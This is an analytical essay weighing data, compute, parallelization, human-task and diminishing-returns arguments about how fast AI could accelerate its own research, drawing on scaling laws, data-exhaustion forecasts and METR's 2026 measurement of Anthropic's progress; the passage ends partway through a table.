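E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows what the well-known ratio of 20 tokens per parameter depends on. If α and β are both about 0.35, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), which equals 20 when B is 2.85 times A. Raising B/A by 10% raises the best ratio by about 31%. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave 40 billion parameters as the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, which implies about 60 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other researchers have confirmed that model size and training data should grow together, but the best ratio seems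 to be lower when the data is better.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3-70B, from 2024, used about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter. The need for text therefore depends partly on how many customers a company expects to serve, just as household spending in Lucas's example depended on how long people expected a tax to last.

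### The forecast and its revision

Villalobos and colleagues have published two versions of their forecast. The table compares the 2022 estimate for high-quality text, which attracted the most attention, with the 2024 estimate.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Books, papers, code, news, Wikipedia and selected web pages | All public text good enough for training, with an allowance for using it more than once |
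| Stock of text | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Range for the stock | 6 to 21 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |
| When developers would use it up | Before 2026, most likely in 2024 | Between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028 |

"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2022) estimated how many words existed in digitised books, scientific papers and public code. It then assumed that these sources made up 30% to 50% of a good training set, as they did in the training sets of the time. For example, if these sources came to 3.6 trillion words and made up 40% of the total, the whole stock would be 9 trillion words. The estimated limit on text therefore depended on the mix of sources developers were then using, just as estimates of potential output depended on recent output.

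According to Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 version, two findings from 2023 changed the estimate. The first was that carefully filtered ordinary web pages make better training data than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. The second was that models can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which raised it another two to five times. Together these findings account for most of the thirtyfold increase.

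The forecast date moved much less than the estimated stock of text. A thirtyfold increase is about five doublings, and training sets were doubling about every 16 months in 2022, so on that trend the larger stock would have lasted another six and a half years. The forecast moved by only about four years, because developers were by then on course to use more text than the old trend implied. When use grows this fast, even a huge error about the stock makes only a modest difference to the date. Using private messages and closed social media, which would seriously violate privacy, could bring the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would delay the shortage by just a year and a half.

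The 2022 estimate was too strict by a factor of about 30, which became clear within two years. Its prediction of demand was good. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than the central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence, so developers reached the supposed limit roughly on time, but there was more usable text beyond it. An earlier calculation by the blogger nostalgebraist had suggested there was too little good text to properly train a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla.

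In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of their 2022 paper, Villalobos and colleagues called their assumptions of steady trends and no major gains in data efficiency "unrealistic". The paper also listed synthetic data and better filtering of poor text among the reasons it might be wrong, and better filtering soon proved to be one.

The 2024 forecast is still the standard one. Chan and colleagues relied on it in September 2026 for their warning about 2028. The forecast's main test is yet to come, although OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text shows no slowdown in 2026.

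The forecast matters less for software-only acceleration. Text runs out because training runs keep getting bigger, and they cannot keep getting bigger on a fixed number of chips. By the 2022 rule, a run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 58 trillion tokens, a fifth of the estimated stock. A million AI researchers working on better algorithms would not raise that figure by themselves. They might raise it indirectly, by designing models that use only some of their parameters for each token and can therefore be trained on more text with the same chips. But the basic data argument assumes that computing grows while text does not, and in software-only acceleration neither grows much.

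### Getting more out of the same text

If training runs keep growing, developers can get more from the text they have by repeating it, but the 2024 estimate already includes most of that gain.

Developers can also train larger models on the same text. In the loss equation, making the model size N very large removes the term A/N^α, but the data term B/D^β stays, so the gain is limited. When α and β are equal and a developer has divided the compute budget well between model size and data, the two terms are the same size, and an infinitely large model would remove half of the avoidable loss. With α at 0.35, making both the model and its training data about 7 times larger would achieve the same reduction, using about 50 times the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training larger models on the same text could at most match a compute increase of about a hundredfold. Training compute has grown four-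 to fivefold a year since 2010, so a hundredfold gain would cover about three years of growth, from 2028 to 2031.

Better algorithms might reduce the amount of text that training requires. The training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If half of that improvement, counted in doublings, came from needing less text, the text needed would have fallen 26-fold over the seven years, or about 1.6-fold a year. Under the 2022 rule, training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year requires about 2.1 times as much text each year, so a 1.6-fold annual gain would make up for much of the missing text, though not all. Nobody knows the true share, however, and Cunningham and colleagues cite research on both sides of whether data will become a bottleneck.

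People learn from far less data than AI models do, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Tom Davidson makes this argument in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The comparison overstates how efficiently people learn, because the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Still, people become good researchers without reading trillions of words, so learning clearly doesn't require as much text as AI models now use. It is much harder to say how soon AI researchers could find a better method.

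### Data from practice

The most important substitute so far is data that models produce. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models get worse when each generation learns from the unfiltered output of the one before. Training on the output of a stronger model works well, but that mostly helps smaller companies catch up, because the strongest model has no better one to copy.

Checking the output solves much of this problem. Suppose a model attempts a hard mathematics problem 100 times and gets it right five times. A program that can recognise a correct answer keeps only those five attempts. The model then trains on work better than its own average, and the improvement comes from the check rather than from new human text. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea, making whatever the model did in its successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the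 inference cost burden?*, it can teach skills that a model would not otherwise show however long it was allowed to think.

In 2024 Epoch AI considered synthetic data reliable only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. AI has since advanced furthest in those fields, and companies now spend heavily on practice tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, and mentions guesses that producing data uses about 20% of their computing power.

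Each task can also take a lot of computing power to run. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15. One round of practice then costs $480, and a company that uses the task in five training runs spends $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks and uses the figure to argue that companies should pay for good ones, so it has a reason to estimate high. If a company spent as much on building each task as on running it, $1 billion would buy about 400,000 tasks.

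It is impossible to tell from public evidence whether 400,000 is a lot. The 2022 rule gives a rough estimate of how much text a training run needs, but companies have published very little of the equivalent research on reinforcement learning, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. There are also hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. Claims that a shortage of practice tasks will cap progress at a particular level therefore have even less evidence behind them than the 2022 forecast did, and so do claims that the supply of tasks will never matter.

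### Slow, costly and noisy feedback

Practice works best when checking the results is quick, cheap and accurate. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It could learn this quickly because the rules of chess determine the result of every game. Self-driving cars also practise in simulation, but their developers have needed decades, partly because they have to test the cars carefully on real roads.

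Biology has all these difficulties. If checking each attempt cost $1,000 in laboratory work, 64 attempts at one task would cost $64,000, compared with $480 in Mechanize's example. Living cells also vary, so biologists have to repeat experiments, and halving the random error takes four times as many repeats. Some results take years however much anyone spends. A trial of a drug to slow ageing, for instance, might have to follow people for 60 years. Better simulations could replace some of these experiments, but biologists would need experimental data to check the simulations.

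Law, management and many other kinds of office work fall in between. No program can reliably tell whether a business strategy was good, so companies pay experts to write tasks and scoring rules. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice tasks for AI companies, told Transformer that the supply of experts is the main constraint. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking them, and there are "only so many" to hire. If a company rushes the work, he said, it will "just produce slop". McIntyre's business benefits from expertise being scarce, but he also sees the shortage first-hand. More capable AI could write more of the tasks itself, although someone would still have to make sure the scoring rewarded good work.

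### Is AI research a field with slow feedback?

Much of AI research has unusually good feedback. An AI system can rewrite a piece of code and find out within minutes whether it runs faster. Chan and colleagues think AI systems can test many changes to their own development this way, and contrast this with biology. AI companies also have detailed records of their own experiments, including failed ones.

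Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, disagrees. He argues in Transformer that research also takes judgement, coordination between teams and experience of running huge computer systems, and that much of this knowledge is in people's heads or does not exist yet. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, AI developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks delays like these could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

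The chipmaking example is convincing, but it applies less to software-only acceleration, which does not require AI to learn how to run a chip factory. There is already some evidence against Reed on research judgement. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. AI can be trained to make such predictions using the results of old experiments, so the training doesn't have to wait for new ones. This training may be less useful for the entirely new approaches that Reed thinks will be hardest for AI, since no past experiment resembles them closely.

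The data argument overlaps with the compute argument when the data must come from new experiments. The laboratory in the previous section has enough chips for 1,000 useful experiments a week. If it trained a model's research judgement with 64 attempts per task, and each attempt needed a new experiment, it could complete about 16 tasks a week. It could complete many more with small experiments, if their results held at large scale. So in AI research a shortage of data is largely a shortage of chips, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent reasons to expect a slow takeoff is partly double-counting.

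Data could still limit what a takeoff achieves outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. AI could therefore get better at AI research very quickly while the need for clinical trials still slowed its progress in medicine.

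## Judging arguments from time, human tasks and harder ideas

Even a laboratory with all the chips and data it wanted might progress slowly, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, people still do part of the work, and each advance may take more effort than the last. Part of each argument is certain, but none of them implies a particular speed without a numerical estimate.

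| Argument | What is certain | What someone has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time | If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. | How short a round can get, and how much each one adds |
| Human tasks | If people do a fixed share of the work at a fixed speed, and nothing can replace that work, they cap the speed of the whole. | The share, and how fast it is shrinking |
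| Harder ideas | In the standard model of research, fully automated progress speeds up by itself only if returns to research effort (r) are above 1. | r |

### Research that cannot happen all at once

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

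The usual models of research have no such limit. They allow for wasted effort, so doubling the number of researchers might speed up progress by only 40%, but with enough doublings, progress can reach any speed. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds another input, parallelization technology, which is anything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them all at once. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 900,000 add nothing.

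The effect on a takeoff depends on how quickly better technology raises this ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual models are still right. If it rises somewhat more slowly, growth can still explode, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

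There are good reasons to believe in the ceiling. Training a model involves long chains of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more experiments side by side, but they do not shorten those chains. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. This should be easier for AIs than for people, because copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell's example is that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

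Some ceiling almost certainly exists at any given moment, but nobody knows how high it is for AI research, and the speed at which it rises has "barely been studied". Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and doesn't use the argument to predict a slow takeoff. The proposed test is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train faster, for the same length of time, and see when extra agents stop helping. Keeping the time fixed separates the effect of crowding from the effect of running out of easy ideas.

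### How short can a research round get?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord illustrates generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, with an example from a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling then takes them one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point computing speed would be infinite.

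Now suppose the rounds take two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, with the tenth round taking a tenth as long as the first. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so speed never becomes infinite. The first two rounds take the same time in both cases, which is why Ord thinks measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

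Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A model can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools, but improving pretraining takes months and developing a new way of making chips takes decades. The faster kinds of improvement would probably run out without progress on the slower ones. Once generation times stopped shrinking, growth would settle into a new exponential, much steeper than today's, and flatten only when AI approached some upper limit.

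The theorem is certain, but it only rules out infinite improvement in a finite time. If each round doubles the quality of AI software and takes three months, software improves 16-fold in a year. If the shortest possible round is one month and every round takes that long, it improves about 4,000-fold. A common estimate of the improvement in recent years is threefold a year. Ord makes the same point about a simple tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

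Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a more informative limit. In this model, a small improvement in AI leads to R times as much improvement in the next development cycle, after allowing for harder ideas. If R is above 1, the effect grows from cycle to cycle. Adding researchers and chips speeds up this growth, but the effect can never grow by more than a factor of R per cycle. With R at 1.5, it can grow at most about fivefold in a year if a cycle takes three months, and about 130-fold if a cycle takes one month. The strength of the time argument therefore depends on the length of the cycle and on R, and nobody has measured R.

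The training run is usually the longest step in the cycle, currently taking three months or more for a large model. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2025 forecast by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI that the largest runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027. It is too early to check that forecast.

Laboratories have a good reason to stop lengthening their training runs. A run uses the methods available on the day it starts, so a very long one finishes with outdated methods. If software improves at a steady exponential rate g, the run that produces the best model by a given date lasts 1/g. At threefold progress a year, that is 11 months. If progress became ten times as fast, the best length would be about five weeks. Laboratories in a takeoff would thus have their own reasons to shorten runs, although a run a tenth as long on the same chips does a tenth of the computing.

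More efficient training gives a laboratory a similar choice. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it could repeat a three-month run in nine days, but the new model would only be as good as the old one. It could instead train for one month and get a model that would previously have required a run three times as large. Or it could avoid a new run by training a finished model further. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how far these workarounds can go.

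### Tasks that stay with people

If people still do part of the research, Amdahl's law caps the speedup, and the cap doubles each time their share of the work halves. Going from 90% automated to 95% raises the cap from 10x to 20x, and going from 99% to 99.5% raises it from 100x to 200x. The cap stops rising when the human share stops falling, so if the last tenth of the work can't be automated for a decade, the cap stays at 10x for that decade.

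AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026. If the other 74% took people as long as before, the whole could go at most 1.35 times as fast. The real limit is higher because AI also helps people with their remaining tasks, but it may be changing quickly, so a single month's figure is of little use in estimating it.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask whether automation can overcome this limit in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model the economy as a network of linked fields. Better software provides more AI researchers, who also design better chips, and better chips run more AI. Higher output then pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of these links outweighs diminishing returns.

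Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can sustain each other if they are linked. Suppose an improvement of 1 in software leads to a further 0.7 in software and 0.4 in hardware, and an improvement of 1 in hardware leads to a further 0.7 in hardware and 0.4 in software. With software alone, the gains would shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. But if both fields improve by 1, each then gains 1.1 (0.7 from itself and 0.4 from the other), and the gains keep growing. Burtsev finds the same effect among laboratories that learn from one another, so the AI industry as a whole could pass the threshold for self-sustaining growth before any single company did.

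In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 13% of tasks in every part of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. In another illustration, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years.

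These figures aren't evidence against the argument from human tasks, because the model behind them rules out such bottlenecks by assumption. It sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks at 1, so a scarce task can't cap the output gained by expanding the others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider such bottlenecks important. If σ is below 1, as in the weak-links model of the whole economy, adding more AI workers to tasks they can already do helps less and less.

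The version of the model with bottlenecks does address human tasks. In it, explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to make up for the drag from the remaining ones. This is a theorem that depends on the model's assumptions, and applying it requires measuring how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest and how fast AI is taking them over. Chan and colleagues point out that data on both are missing. They also note that the result covers automation of hardware research as well as software, so it applies less directly to software-only acceleration. They describe it as showing what could happen "in principle", and that claim calls for as much caution as a sceptic's claim about what could happen in principle.

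People might also choose to keep doing some tasks themselves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI is able to do from research that it actually does, since regulation or slow adoption can keep AI from doing work it is capable of. A company that requires human approval for each large experiment could keep progress close to human speed even if its AI needed no help. But the company could drop that rule in a day if it feared a rival was about to overtake it.

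### Returns to research effort

The argument from harder ideas uses an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The parameter λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0.5, it raises the speed by 41%. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

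growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows as A rises. But after full automation, better software means more or better AI researchers. If E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it increases when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

When progress is steady, r is also roughly the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The best-known data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, which is growth of about 35% a year. Research effort in chipmaking grew 18-fold over the same period, or about 7% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5.

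So each doubling took far more researchers than the last, yet r was well above 1. Chip progress did not accelerate explosively, because most of the researchers were people, and doubling the density of a chip doesn't double the number of people who can design chips. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't show that automated research would slow down, which depends on *how much* harder they get. In the same study's figures, as Chan and colleagues report them, the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold. After full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace could increase the number of automated researchers 100-fold in months or years.

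An estimate of r from chipmaking doesn't apply to AI software, and the Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a good estimate for frontier AI is hard to get. The chipmaking estimate also counts all research spending, including equipment. Software-only acceleration depends on the return to extra thinking alone, which is lower.

Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, which come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 study of three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values below 1. The evidence therefore favours an r above 1, but too weakly to support a confident forecast.

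### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a timetable. They average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, based on recent progress. Progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, which take

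4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The calculation ignores shortages of compute and data. The table repeats it with other numbers.

| Assumptions | First doubling | Each later doubling, compared with the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of Chan and colleagues (r = 1.39) | 4.5 months | 76% as long | Ten times as fast after 17 months |
| Same r, but with λ = 1 and β = 0.72 | 4.5 months | 82% as long | Ten times as fast after 23 months |
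| Same λ and β, but software starts by improving threefold a year | 7.6 months | 76% as long | Ten times as fast after 29 months |
| r = 1.1 (λ = 1.11, β = 1.01) | 4.5 months | 93% as long | Ten times as fast after 5 years |
| r = 1 | 4.5 months | Equally long | No change in pace |
| r = 0.8 (λ = 0.81, β = 1.01) | 4.5 months | 15% longer | Less than a third as fast after 6 years |

The second row is there because a λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but people working on the same problem usually get in one another's way. Most models assume that λ is at most 1. Correcting λ alone adds only six months. The result depends far more on r, since lowering r from 1.39 to 1.1 turns a year and a half into five years.

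The timetable also conflicts with the time argument. In the first row, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, which is less than a large training run takes, and the ninth takes about two weeks. This is possible only if most of the later improvement comes from changes that do not need a long new run, or if each run brings several doublings at once.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) works out how such sensitivity affects a forecast. If the exponent, λ − β here, might be only slightly above zero, the average waiting time for an explosion is infinite, even though an explosion is certain for any positive value. By the formula above, the doublings would all be over in 19 months if λ − β were 0.39, but they would take 54 years at 0.01 and more than 500 years at 0.001. A few cases with values this small dominate the average, so a forecaster should give a median and a range instead.

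The last row of the table starts from today's pace, which is why it seems to support the sceptic. But full automation could begin with a jump, since a company would go from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions. If that jump made progress ten times as fast and r was 0.8, the first doubling would take two weeks instead of 4.5 months, and nine doublings would take less than eight months. That is quicker than in the first row, even though r is below 1. Progress would then slow, but it would take more than two years to fall back to today's pace, and by then software would have doubled about 17 times.

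The size of the jump is a guess, and a shortage of chips or the difficulty of coordinating millions of researchers could make it much smaller. But the example shows that both sides put too much weight on whether r is above or below 1. The size of the initial jump may matter more for the first year or two.

### Is the estimated r too high or too low?

Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power grew very quickly. Given the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found, r would be lower if the stock of chips were fixed.

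The possible error is large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a similar ratio, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of all research inputs, including compute. They assume that inputs have roughly tripled each year. If efficiency has also tripled each year, the ratio is 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole development process, giving ratios from 0.8 to 2.1. For pretraining at small scale, where extra chips should inflate the figures least, the estimate is 1.5-fold a year, giving a ratio below 0.4.

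Other errors would make r too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out later training and better tools, which have contributed a great deal to recent models. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers. Chan and colleagues object that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If AI systems improve in ways that adding researchers cannot match, research effort rises faster than the model assumes.

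Some errors could go in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which misses anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field. Their estimates also concern the efficiency of training models, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can use depends more directly on the efficiency of running them. Economists have tested equations like this one on technologies that improved by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold when research effort grows a thousandfold.

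### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

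Their condition multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1
- the rise in research productivity for each extra point on the index, which is unknown
- the points gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency

Each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, which adds about seven points. If the return to research is 1, ideas are then so much harder to find that keeping up the same pace takes three times the research effort. The seven points therefore have to triple research productivity, so each must raise it by a little over 15%.

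To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of that date. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

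The 9% is the weakest number in the calculation. It is based on a fourfold gain that people reported from their own impressions, in a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineers also speed up only part of the research.

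However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first ten points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised that to 4 times, the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be 18% a point, above the threshold.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. The 6.5 is the best-measured of the three numbers behind it, though it depends on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. The return to research is much less certain. If it is 2.1, the top of the range above, the threshold falls to about 7% and the 9% figure exceeds it. If it is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 19%.

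Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking engineers. Older research on how well extra running time makes up for less training implies that one point on the index is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The overall effect on research depends on how much of its budget a laboratory spends on running these AI researchers. To reach the threshold, it would have to spend about half its research budget this way if the gain is 30%, and spending all of it would barely be enough if the gain is 15%. Laboratories do not publish this share. It was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

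Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR, and said they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The figures are reasonable evidence that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining when AI coding agents were new, but much weaker evidence about late 2026. A laboratory could get a better figure by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much they achieve.

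## Checking the arguments against measured progress

Suppose someone argued in 2025 that AI could at most double the pace of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If a laboratory then made progress three times as fast but also doubled its chips, the argument could still be right, because in the CES formula doubling the chips doubles the ceiling, to four times the original pace. To check a bottleneck argument against data, a reader therefore needs to know the predicted pace and date, and whether the scarce input stayed fixed in the meantime.

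Few arguments pass even the first part of that check. Lambert, for example, gave no figure. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who objected to the usual ceiling calculation, made one of the rare numerical forecasts. Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

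The most detailed measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

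The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covered models Anthropic had not released. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
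| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

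METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help. So most of the estimated gain came from people working with AI, well before full automation.

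Greenblatt's forecast looks too low on these numbers. If 80% of the extra pace came from AI, the main estimate implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate for all developers implies about 1.3 times, which is at the top of the range Greenblatt gave. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt does not argue for tight compute limits, so the low forecasts did not come only from people who do.

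Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also highlights that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most relevant finding in METR's assessment for judging bottleneck arguments, and it is among the hardest to check.

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, or the details of its analysis of bottlenecks and its forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

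The finding deserves more weight than a statement from Anthropic, because METR reached its own conclusions and was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted material. It deserves less weight than a published dataset, because outsiders who doubt the claim that no bottleneck is in sight cannot find out which bottlenecks METR considered.

### Did Anthropic just catch up?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another explanation for the speedup in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly the same time. According to nostalgebraist, this earlier acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models had no similar acceleration until late 2025,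 when their scores also began to rise about twice as fast.

Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Coding agents can't explain OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because they were not good enough yet. Perhaps Anthropic learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. That would fit METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since the industry had already gone through most of the change.

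METR also thinks other factors played a role in late 2025, but its account differs from this one on what has kept the pace high since. If Anthropic made a one-time switch to a better method, the pace should stay near twice the old one or drop back as the method's easy gains run out. If AI labour is responsible, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. A year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, at least for anyone who hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

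The shape of the curve is also open to argument. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models only, one could argue for the jump and no change in trend. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends a good deal on a few unreleased models.

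The choice of baseline matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the reason for the increase. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

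### Cotra's calculation

To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

| Step | Result | Kind of premise |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms | Algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast as before | Identity, plus an estimate of how much algorithms contributed in the past |
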